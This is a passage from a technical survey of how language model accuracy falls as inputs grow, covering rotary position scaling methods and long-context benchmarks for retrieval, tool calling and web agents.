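The results of a synthetic experiment were close to this prediction. The researchers generated sequences of 4,096 noisy numbers in blocks that shared a hidden value, and trained a small two-layer model to recall the number 16 places back. The task stayed the same while the block length B varied from 32 to 2,048. As the blocks got longer, the model shifted to slower pairs, and the average speed followed 3.02/B, compared with the theory's 3.14/B. Larger models trained on school mathematics problems also shifted to slower pairs when the problems required more steps.

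On this account, slow pairs encode position coarsely over long ranges and do not just carry content. This complicates the second step of Gelberg and colleagues' argument, but it also suggests another way rescaling can go wrong. Slowing a pair by a factor of s stretches the distances it responds to by the same factor, which helps only if the relevant distances in the longer text are stretched as well.

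The researchers illustrated this with a model trained on lists of eight item-label pairs, in which the right answer was always near the middle. When they doubled the list's length, the unscaled model attended the same number of places back as before. With Position Interpolation at s = 2, it attended near the middle of the longer list. Interpolation would therefore help if the task were to find the middle of the list, but hurt if it were to find the item a fixed number of places back.

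Ordinary language seems to tolerate rescaled positions fairly well. The paper reports that the statistical dependence between tokens falls off with distance in a similar way whether the tokens are short or long, which is indirect evidence that the pattern repeats at different scales. Arithmetic lacks this property. When the researchers gave Llama 2 7B longer lists of unrelated sums, the number of sums grew but the digits within each one stayed just as close together. Position Interpolation let the model answer some sums correctly past 4,096 tokens but reduced accuracy at every length. At 16,000 tokens, the model's perplexity on the answer digits was about 16, worse than the 10 it would get by guessing.

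An agent's context probably involves both long and short distances. More tool calls put more text between a request and the record that answers it, but an identifier stays next to its label and its characters stay in the same order. YaRN should handle this mix better than Position Interpolation because, in Llama 2, it leaves rotary pairs with wavelengths below 128 tokens unchanged, and these pairs can rank distances of up to about 64 tokens. The arithmetic experiment did not include YaRN, so this is a prediction.

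## How accuracy falls as the input grows

Whatever limit rotary embedding sets in theory, researchers can measure accuracy directly by giving a model the same kind of task at several input lengths and recording how often it succeeds. Accuracy often starts to fall well before the input reaches the supported length, but how soon and how far it falls depend on the task.

### Usable length

Let A(n) be a model's accuracy on a task when the input has n tokens, and let a be the accuracy the user needs. The usable length is the largest tested n for which A(n) is at least a, both at that length and at every shorter tested length. It is undefined until someone chooses both the task and a.

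One example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that accepts 128,000 tokens. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested it on two question-answering tasks from RULER. In both, the model has to find the answer to a question in one or more of the documents it is given.

| Task | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
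| QA1 | 90.4 | 87.2 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| QA2 | 71.2 | 71.4 | 69.4 | 68.4 | 67.0 | 63.2 |

GPT-4o's usable length depends on the task and the accuracy the user needs, even though its supported length stays the same. If the user needs 85 percent accuracy, the usable length is at least 128K on QA1, but on QA2 the model falls short even at 4K. On QA2, the usable length is 8K for a requirement of 70 percent, 64K for 65 percent, and at least 128K for 60 percent.

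The condition about shorter lengths matters because accuracy doesn't always fall steadily. With a pass mark of 88 percent, GPT-4o passes QA1 at 4K, fails at 8K and passes again at 128K. Differences of a point or so are probably noise, but much larger reversals also occur. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes a test in which models had to count the relevant records in a text. With 20 records to count, Google's Gemma was right in 0 of 30 attempts at 5,000 tokens, 21 of 30 at 8,000 and 0 of 30 at 15,000. The cause is unknown. A developer who tested only at 8,000 tokens would have greatly overestimated the model's accuracy at the other two lengths.

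Accuracy can fall as an input grows because of several changes that happen together and call for different remedies. The model has more text to search, and more of that text may resemble the answer. The answer may also be further from the beginning or the end. Even without these effects, the added length itself can lower accuracy.

### More text to search

GPT-4o's loss of 8 points on QA2 between 4K and 128K could have come from the number of documents or from misleading passages in them. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested the two separately on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. (Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable.)

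The researchers hid one sentence, the needle, in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. They kept the needle and question fixed and tested eight lengths of surrounding text. For each question they wrote eight needles, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it. They measured this similarity by converting each question and needle into vectors that represent meaning and computing the cosine of the angle between them. For the essays, it ranged from 0.445 to 0.775.

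As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the half of the needles less similar to the question than for the more similar half. The better models found even the loosely worded needles at short lengths, so the added text made them hard to find. Passkey tests miss this problem because the question names exactly what to look for.

An earlier benchmark, NoLiMa, already relied less on matching words between the question and the text. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that someone lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Chroma points out that 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge of this kind, so a low score may reflect missing knowledge as well as a failed search.

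Chroma also tested the models on chat histories, using 306 questions from the LongMemEval benchmark. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and trimmed versions with only the relevant parts averaged about 300. Every model did much better on the trimmed versions. Letting the models reason before answering raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the history did not contain the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it contained both.

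Chroma used YaRN to extend the Qwen models' context window from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens, so some of their loss in accuracy may come from the scaling. But accuracy fell in all four model families, so YaRN can't be the general explanation.

### Text that resembles the answer

For the second test, Chroma chose a needle that models could find easily at any input length and added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the needle was a tip to write every week. Each of the four distractors changed one detail. One gave advice from a professor, another gave the worst advice, a third gave advice from high school, and the last gave advice the author no longer believed in.

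A single distractor lowered accuracy, and all four together lowered it further. These drops grew as the input got longer. Some distractors did more harm than others, and when the needle was hidden among scientific papers, one lowered accuracy clearly more than the other three.

When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Both count as errors in an accuracy score, but a user can catch the first far more easily.

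Four distractors are few compared with the number in a list of similar records. In the list of people and cats that Hu and colleagues used, nearly every line was a distractor. Lengthening such a list also adds distractors, so a plot of accuracy against length doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of distractors.

Surrounding text can affect accuracy even when it is unrelated to the question. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the essays and papers. One might expect the opposite, since a stray sentence should stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma has no explanation for the result.

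### The position of the answer

In 2023, researchers reported that models used evidence well when it was at the beginning or end of an input, but less well when it was in between. The effect became known as "lost in the middle", and many later tests vary the position of the evidence to check for it.

*General Decision Models* (2026) reports that three recent models were still least accurate when the sentence supporting the answer was near the middle of the input. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model whose output is restricted to a set of permitted answers. The researchers used the simplest question type in BABILong, where one sentence supports each answer, and grouped the results by that sentence's relative position. They tested inputs of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and averaged each model's accuracy over the three lengths. These inputs are short for DeepSeek-V4, which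 supports a million tokens.

Chroma, however, placed its needles at 11 positions and found no notable difference in accuracy. This is likely because the needle was the only sentence on its subject, whereas a BABILong passage contains other facts of the same kind. Position mattered again when Chroma asked models to copy a row of text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in it. The models placed that word correctly most often when it came early, especially in long rows. The effect of position therefore seems to depend on the task.

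Benchmarks that use different questions at different lengths can't isolate the effect of position or of any other single factor. On LongBench, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5 percent on examples of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 percent on examples of around 20,000 tokens, but the longer examples may also have been harder.

### Length alone

Du and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length by using problems that models solve well in short prompts: school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), small programming tasks (HumanEval), and a task of their own in which the model adds 3 of 50 listed numbers. They put the information needed for each problem at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays.

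In separate runs, the researchers asked the model to recite each problem word for word and counted any difference as a failure. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as in the short version, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2 points. Across all experiments, the paper reports losses of 13.9 to 85 percent, which appear to be percentage points. Much of the loss occurred at shorter input lengths. By 7,000 tokens, Llama had lost 59 of its original 96 points on the adding task, while its recitation score had fallen by only 8.

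The recitation test shows that the information was available to the model, but not that the model was using it. A model that can recite a passage when told to may still attend to it poorly while solving a problem. Three further experiments narrow down the cause.

1. **Spaces as filler.** The researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain nothing to be distracted by. With 30,000 of them, Llama lost 48 points on the adding task and Mistral-7B lost 30 on GSM8K. In one example with 25,000 spaces, the model correctly worked out that x2 was 100 and then declined to calculate x2 + 46, on the grounds that it didn't know x2.
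2. **Masked filler.** They blocked the model from attending to the filler at all. It then saw exactly the same tokens as in the short prompt, only further apart.
3. **Evidence next to the question.** They moved the spaces to the front, so that the evidence came directly before the question. With 30,000 spaces, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

The masking results are the most surprising:

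| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Both models use rotary embedding, so masking changes only the angle between the evidence and the question, which makes this an unusually clean test of the effect of distance. Llama lost 11 points on both the adding task and MMLU with only 3,750 masked tokens, less than half the 8,192-token context Meta trained it on before extending it, so even familiar angles reduced accuracy.

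Placing the evidence next to the question keeps the rotary angle between them the same as in the short prompt. The loss in that experiment must therefore have another source, probably the spaces themselves, which take some of the attention weight and are unusual in a prompt. "Length alone" thus covers at least two mechanisms, distance and competition for attention. Masking removes only the competition, and moving the evidence removes only the distance.

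Most of the large losses come from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Length had a much smaller and less regular effect on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost nothing on the adding task, 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU. Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 points on MMLU and 1.8 on HumanEval and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The paper also lists a loss of 67.6 points on MMLU for a Claude model, more than any loss for Llama or Mistral in the table above. But it prints identical figures for that model on two other tasks, so the Claude results may contain a copying error.

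As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose having the model recite the relevant evidence first. A new prompt then contains only that evidence and the question, so the model answers from a short input. On GSM8K with about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. Without filler, it raised accuracy from 70.6 to 76.2 percent, so perhaps 6 of the 31 points gained with filler are unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained 4 points on QA2 at 32K and 2.2 at 128K, but nothing on QA1 at 128K. The method depends on the model finding the right evidence, because the second prompt won't contain the answer if the model recites the wrong passage.

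### When every item matters

Reciting the evidence helps little when the task depends on the whole input. An agent that reconciles a list of invoices, for example, has to process every one. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested this kind of work with long lists of simple records. Depending on the task, the models had to do sums, sort short lists of identifiers, look up the words that codes stood for, or rearrange a table. They had to write out a correct result for every record.

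The score is the share of records that are exactly right. The stated lengths include the output, which is about as long as the input, so "128K" means about 65,000 tokens of input and 61,000 of output.

| Model | 4K | 128K | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.909 | 0.554 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.883 | 0.441 | 50% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.711 | 0.138 | 81% |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 0.719 | 0.036 | 95% |

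The average relative loss across the seven models that completed the full test was 62.8 percent. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. At 128K, DeepSeek got 96.1 percent of the sums right but only 26.2 percent of the table entries. For a user who needs 95 percent accuracy, its usable length at this scale is therefore much less than 128K for tables, but at least 128K for arithmetic if it also reaches 95 percent at the shorter lengths.

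DeepSeek completed 41 of the 240 longest documents, or 17.1 percent, without an error. Qwen3.5-122B completed 11, a smaller Qwen3.5 model completed 2, and the other four models completed none. A document can contain hundreds or thousands of records, so if DeepSeek's errors had been spread evenly, even its arithmetic score of 96.1 percent would have left almost no document of that size without an error. The errors must have been concentrated in some documents.

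Many of the errors occurred because the models lost their place in the list. When Willette and colleagues removed the record numbers, accuracy fell by 64.3 percent on sorting and 66.4 percent on lookups. The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, since skipping one record misaligns every later line. The models still followed the instruction to sort, but they often wrote a correctly sorted version of the wrong list. Shuffling the records but keeping their numbers reduced accuracy less than removing the numbers and keeping the order, so giving every record a stable number is a practical precaution.

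These results probably understate what the models can do, because Willette and colleagues turned reasoning off or as low as possible and provided no tools. They also left out closed models, which often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification. A model that writes 61,000 tokens also reads its own earlier output, including its mistakes, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone.

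### Frontier models in 2026

The best models now lose little accuracy on retrieval, even at several hundred thousand tokens. Their accuracy still drops noticeably when they have to follow links through a long input, and the drop is large when they have to keep track of many changes.

The retrieval results come from Multi-Round Coreference Resolution (MRCR). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for the version with eight similar items. The standard test for following links is Graphwalks, in which the input describes a large network of nodes. In its breadth-first version, the model must work outwards from one node along the links. Agentpedia quotes the Claude scores from the system card, a document of test results that Anthropic publishes with each model.

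| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR (256K–512K, 512K–1M) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| MRCR (256K–512K, 512K–1M) | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| Graphwalks, breadth-first (256K, 1M) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Graphwalks, breadth-first (256K, 1M) | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

The error rate on the longest MRCR conversations fell from 26.2 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.7 percent with GPT-6 Astra. These are each model's best scores at any reasoning setting, so lower settings may do worse. MRCR is a demanding retrieval test with built-in distractors, so its results are much stronger evidence than those of a passkey test.

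Scores on Graphwalks have also risen quickly. The LLM Stats leaderboard *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists 45.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 61.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 80.0 for Claude Mythos Preview on inputs over 128,000 tokens. Mythos 5 still lost nearly 12 points between 256K and 1M tokens. Some of that drop comes from a harder task, because a longer input describes a larger network. On an easier version that asks only for the nodes linking directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at 1M.

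Anthropic has since stopped reporting this kind of test. Its *System Cards* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) each list only one long-context test, ProgramBench. The model gets a finished program and its documentation and has to write code that behaves the same way, in sessions that can fill the million-token window. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6 percent of the hidden checks, compared with 86.3 for Fable 5 and 85.4 for Opus 5. This test is closer to real work than Graphwalks, but its score combines sessions of many lengths, so readers can't work out a usable length from it.

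The best independent evidence comes from *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It compared recall, measured by parts of RULER and a similar benchmark, with state tracking and pattern learning. In state tracking, the model reads a long series of changes and must report the final result, such as which cup a ball is under after many swaps or what a file contains after many edits. In pattern learning, it must infer a tendency from many examples, such as a chess player's style, and predict what comes next.

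At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other closed models in the study scored close to the maximum on recall, so RULER-style questions no longer separate the leading models. But on the study's new tasks, which involve tracking cups, piles of coins and orders in a market, the same models often did no better than a naive strategy such as guessing. At 128,000 tokens, the strongest open models scored over 90 percent on recall but near or below the naive baselines on the new tasks. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, some models lost as much as 80 percent of their score on the new tasks, while recall hardly changed.

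Part of the loss in state tracking was unsurprising, since a longer input contains more changes and missing one can make the answer wrong. The results for pattern learning are stronger evidence that length itself does harm, because more examples should make a tendency easier to infer. Some models did improve at moderate lengths, but their scores then fell as the harm from a longer input outweighed the benefit of the extra information.

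Extra reasoning didn't solve the problem. Yen and colleagues found that raising the reasoning limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 didn't help further. Some models tried to write down every swap and ran out of tokens before answering. A tight output limit can also prevent models from finishing simpler tasks. In the counting test from *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Qwen3-32B had to find a single record in 100,000 tokens without YaRN. It succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts without reasoning and 14 of 30 with it, and 12 of the 16 failures with reasoning had hit the limit of 4,096 output tokens. In a separate run with YaRN, the average was higher with reasoning at every length.

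Accuracy can also fall when tasks get harder but stay the same length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic tasks, some at a fixed length of 128,000 tokens and others of up to 365,000. Several did quite well on the easier versions, but accuracy fell sharply for all of them as the tasks became harder. A good score at 128,000 tokens therefore applies only to tasks of similar difficulty.

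The *LEAPS* results do not cover GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, which may do better. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to write code to solve the tracking tasks. An agent that can run programs could calculate the exact state of an order book, however long the list of orders. It would have more trouble with a long conversation in which a customer keeps changing their mind, because a program can't easily extract the changes.

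## Tool calls in long contexts

Most of the tests described so far used essays, documents or plain lists, but an agent's context contains other material. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's history as the user's request followed by every observation, action and tool result up to the current step. The context also includes the tool descriptions.

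Tool descriptions are often nearly identical. In a booking agent's catalogue, the searches for hotels, flights and cars all take places and dates, so a few words distinguish one tool from another. *NTILC* (2026) reports that models select tools less accurately as the catalogue grows, particularly because irrelevant tools interfere.

Tool results usually arrive as nested JSON, where every record repeats the same labels and the value that matters may be several levels down. They can also be very long. According to *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Gaur and Lane, 2026), web agents read the underlying structure of each page, which routinely takes up tens of thousands of tokens at every step.

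Some values change during a session. For instance, after the traveller in the earlier example moves the flight, the context contains two lists of offers, and the model has to use the later one. A needle test with one correct sentence doesn't test this. The context also contains text the model wrote itself, including plans and calls that may have been wrong.

In LongFuncEval, Kate and colleagues at IBM separately lengthened the tool catalogue, a tool's response and the conversation. They tested nine models that accept about 128,000 tokens, but did not use every model in every experiment.

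### A growing tool catalogue

The first experiment used 858 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of single tool calls. Kate and colleagues pooled the benchmark's functions, removed duplicate names, and added random functions to each request as distractors. The catalogue grew in steps from 8,192 tokens to 120,000. They placed the right tool 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through the list. (To save money, they ran GPT-4o at only three lengths and three positions.)

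The benchmark's software scores a call by parsing it into an abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of code. It then checks the function name and arguments against the accepted answer without running the call. These are the percentages of correct calls on the simplest group of requests:

| Model | Best score | 120,000 tokens, worst position | 120,000 tokens, best position |
|---|---|---|---|
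| GPT-4o | 94 | 74 | 83 |
| ToolACE-8B | 92 | 28 | 71 |
| BitAgent-8B | 92 | 12 | 57 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 14 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92 | 2 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93 | 19 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86 | 9 | 17 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 81 | 8 | 18 |

Excluding Mistral-large, the paper summarizes the losses as about 7 to 85 percent, but its detailed results range from about 11 to 89. These figures seem to be percentage points, since the paper lists Mistral-large's fall from 94 percent to zero as a loss of 94.

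The position of the correct tool mattered a great deal in the largest catalogues. ToolACE-8B, BitAgent-8B and Llama-3.1-70B tended to do better when the tool came late in the list. Granite did worst when the tool was in the middle.

Kate and colleagues describe three common errors: output the software could not parse, calls to the wrong function, and calls to the right function with wrong arguments. With small tool catalogues, formatting errors were less frequent and wrong arguments were typical. With large ones, weaker models often got the format wrong, while stronger models usually got it right but called the wrong function.

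Mistral-large stopped producing usable calls at 120,000 tokens. When asked for the area of a triangle, it calculated the correct answer, 25, in prose. That scored zero because an agent's surrounding program would have had no call to run. In another case it wrote the function name as prime_factors instead of get_prime_factors. When asked for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 15, it kept subtracting 12 for 3,372 tokens. Counted with Mistral's own tokenizer, the prompts were over 127,000 tokens long, close to the limit of the model's supported length.

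Random distractors are probably easier to dismiss than the near-duplicates in a real catalogue, so these scores may be higher than a real catalogue of the same size would produce. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the catalogue's length (120,000 tokens) from the effect of the number of tools (741). Accuracy can fall with far fewer tools. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2 in scenarios with one tool and 62.3 with seven. At LongFuncEval's average of roughly 165 tokens per tool, seven descriptions take up little more than 1,000 tokens, so the catalogue's length probably didn't cause the drop. The scenarios with more tools may simply have been harder.

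### Longer tool responses

The second experiment tested reading and involved no tool calls. Each model got a JSON response from one of five Booking.com functions and a question about it. Some of the 566 questions asked for a single value, such as a rental car's cleanliness rating. Others required filtering, such as listing every car with free cancellation, or a calculation over many records, such as finding the lowest price. Kate and colleagues wrote code to extract the correct answers from the JSON.

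The merged responses were 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 tokens long, and each shorter one was the beginning of a longer one. The relevant record came first at every length.

| Model | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 64 | 7% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 57 | 39 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74 | 35 | 52% |
| ToolACE-8B | 50 | 15 | 70% |
| BitAgent-8B | 50 | 6 | 88% |
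| Mistral-large | 72 | 6 | 91% |

Llama-3.1-8B went against the trend. It tended to wrap its answers in unrequested JSON at short context lengths, but stopped doing so at 80,000 tokens.

GPT-4o's performance fell only slightly on average, but it fell by 10 to 20 percent on questions that required filtering or calculation. Some of this decline is expected, because a longer response contains more records to process. The questions about a single value are therefore better evidence of an effect of length itself.

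In another run, the response stayed at 80,000 tokens while the record moved from first position to eighth. Every model did better with the record in eighth position than in first. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged only from 61 to 65 percent across the positions, while Mistral-large's ranged from 6 to 26 percent. The depth of a value within the JSON had no clear effect, although all the models did badly on answers seven levels down.

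The scoring was strict, so some errors were again errors of format. One question was to give the duration of the shortest flight from Los Angeles to Paris in seconds, with no other text. The correct answer was 39,300. QwQ-32B instead began a long explanation, in which it subtracted the local departure time from the local arrival time without accounting for the time difference.

### Longer conversations

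For the third experiment, Kate and colleagues took 100 conversations from ComplexFuncBench, added a fact near the start of each, and ended each with a request that depended on that fact. For example, the user might mention where the office is and much later ask for the weather there. In one version the user stated the fact, and in the other it appeared in the JSON result of an earlier tool call. The score is again the percentage of correct calls.

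| Model | User's words, 10K | User's words, 80K | JSON, 10K | JSON, 80K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96 | 99 | 38 | 19 |
| BitAgent-8B | 49 | 28 | 87 | 32 |
| ToolACE-8B | 24 | 10 | 91 | 29 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 15 | 5 | 82 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40 | 10 | 23 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24 | 22 | 10 |

The paper's summary gives losses of 13 to 40 percent, which understates some of these results. Granite lost 78 points on the JSON version.

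For Llama-3.1-70B, whether a fact came from the user or from a JSON tool result mattered much more than the length of the conversation. The model hardly ever failed to use something the user had said 80,000 tokens earlier, but it failed most of the time on JSON even at 10,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, three of the smaller models instead failed more often on what the user had said than on JSON. The reason is unclear, but ToolACE and BitAgent may have learned to take arguments from tool results because they specialize in tool calling.

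Kate and colleagues attribute long-context trouble mainly to rotary embedding, because attention scores tend to decay with distance. They also mention the amount of needed information and how scattered it is. They did not test the rotary explanation, since they never changed or removed a model's rotations. Decay is consistent with the advantage of late positions but not with Granite's weakness in the middle of the catalogue. Decay alone also cannot explain why Llama-3.1-70B, with the same rotations and total length, scored 99 percent on one version of the conversation test and 19 percent on the other.

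### Dense and sparse logs of equal length

In LongFuncEval, inputs with more tokens also had more records. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the total length fixed in *AgentLongBench* and varied how densely the tool results filled it.

The test uses logs of a guessing game about Pokémon. In each round, an agent searches a database for Pokémon with certain attributes and guesses one. The game then shows which of the guess's attributes match the hidden target. A script played the games, so the tested model only reads the log and answers a question about it. The logs run from 32,000 tokens to 4 million.

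In the concise format, the search tool returns only the names that meet every condition. In the verbose format, it returns a separate full list for each condition, so the log reaches the same length in far fewer rounds. Some questions are about the tool results, such as whether a name appears in two given rounds, and others are about the game's feedback, such as how many attributes a guess got right.

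For each question, Fang and colleagues counted the tokens that a model has to go through to find and assemble the evidence. These are the averages for logs of 128,000 tokens, with GPT-4.1's accuracy:

| Format | Question about | Tokens to go through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | Game feedback | 536 | 68.2 |
| Concise | Game feedback | 2,044 | 47.3 |
| Concise | Tool results | 3,041 | 36.0 |
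| Verbose | Tool results | 11,440 | 25.3 |

Among logs of equal length, accuracy fell as the number of tokens to go through increased. Dense tool results lowered accuracy when they contained the answer. When the answer was in the feedback, GPT-4.1 did better with the verbose format, probably because it had far fewer rounds to keep track of.

The 11-point loss on tool results is less certain than the 21-point gain on feedback. The benchmark has only 75 questions of each kind at this length in each setting, so chance could account for much of the loss. The verbose format may also make some questions harder in themselves. For example, counting how often a name occurs in a round means checking several lists instead of one.

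Fang and colleagues also replaced all the names and attributes with codes such as Item_84. On the task of deducing the hidden target, GPT-4.1 had scored roughly 30 to 40 percent at shorter lengths with real Pokémon, but nearly every model scored close to zero with codes. The models had apparently relied on what they already knew about Pokémon, which would not help agents that handle internal records such as a company's booking references.

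### Web agents with long histories

In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models act on live websites. They split each of 56 tasks that an agent had already completed into two parts, the second of which depended on the first. For instance, an agent might first look for hotels near an airport and then be asked for restaurants near "that airport".

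Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached a set length between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. Each inserted step contained a thought, an action, a reflection and a web address, so the filler resembled text an agent writes itself. A run counted as a success only if the agent passed every required checkpoint, such as loading a certain page.

Without the filler, success rates were between 40 and 50 percent. In long histories, they fell to 10 percent or less for some models, but not all. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 had dropped from 44.4 to 2.7 percent, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 46.2 to 21.2 percent.

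The two conditions differ in more than length. After inserting the filler, Chung and colleagues also moved the agent to the web page where the last unrelated task had ended. The agent then had to work out which website it needed and go back to it, whereas an agent without filler was already there. This probably explains part of the sharp initial drop.

Agents most often failed by running out of steps, either because they repeated an action that did not work or because they made slow progress. GPT-4.1 got stuck in loops in 44 percent of its runs and o4-mini in 43 percent, even though the instructions told them how to break out. GPT-4.1 also never returned to the right website in 72 percent of its runs, and the other three models failed to do so in 40 to 48 percent. In many of these runs, the agent carried on with the last unrelated task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais,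 2026) concludes from this study that agents lost track of their goal and looped, and that outright retrieval failure was not the main cause, but these figures suggest otherwise. Looping and retrieval failure can occur in the same run, because an agent that has forgotten the website may keep trying the wrong one.

### Results published in 2026

Agents built on newer models start with higher scores but still lose most of their score in large environments. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave agents 15 office-style tasks, such as collecting every final exam from a course website and a mailbox into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the amount of data grew. The lengths below count the tokens of tool output that an agent would need to read, and a task counts as solved only if the final result is entirely correct.

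| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

Some of Claude's decline comes from exceeding its context window. At 128K, its sessions averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its 200,000-token window, and the test program cut off the oldest text. GPT-5.2's score had fallen by almost half at 128K, but cut-off text cannot explain most of that fall because its sessions averaged only 141,000 tokens in a 400,000-token window. However, more data means more records to get right, so the score would fall even if the error rate per record stayed constant.

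The individual failures resemble those in static tests, but they also affect what the agent does next. One agent had to find all the products that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Another correctly read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Agents also renamed columns despite instructions to leave them unchanged.

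Reliability depends on the number of steps as well as the amount of data. In *GuardianAgentBench*, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 82.3 in one-turn scenarios to 51.2 in seven-turn scenarios, a steeper drop than when tools were added. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but no model shown exceeded 10 percent on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes. The agents were weakest when they had to infer information the instructions did not give, track several items or cope with a changing environment. Errors can also compound over longer tasks, so these figures do not measure the effect of context length alone.

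There is some direct evidence that shorter contexts still help recent models. In *You don't need long context* (2026), compacting the history raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 5.6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. The paper also reports a 4.4-point gain for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tool calling with and without YaRN

No published experiment appears to have run the same model on the same tool-calling tasks with and without YaRN. The closest comparison comes from Jan, which makes software for running language models locally. Its Jan-Nano-128k model answers factual questions using search tools, and Jan's instructions for serving it enable YaRN with a factor of 3.2. Jan reports a 15 percent improvement over the 32K version on complex multi-document tasks, but these are two different models, so the improvement may come from training. The model card, *Jan nano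 128k*, describes YaRN as a method that often worsens performance as the context grows, and presents this model as an exception.

Researchers have made parts of the comparison on tasks other than tool calling. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) used YaRN to extend two sizes of Llama 2 to five context lengths each, between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, and scored the resulting models over a range of input lengths. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* showed that a model can score very differently with zero-shot YaRN than with YaRN built into fine-tuning, so a test on tool calls would need to include both.

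A model such as Qwen3-8B, with a trained length of 32,768 tokens, would be suitable:

| Session length | Settings to compare | What the difference would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,768 tokens | YaRN off, s = 2 and s = 4 | The cost of rescaling when the model doesn't need it |
| 32,768 to 131,072 tokens | YaRN at s = 4, and YaRN off with the history cropped to 32,768 | Whether the model makes use of the extra text |
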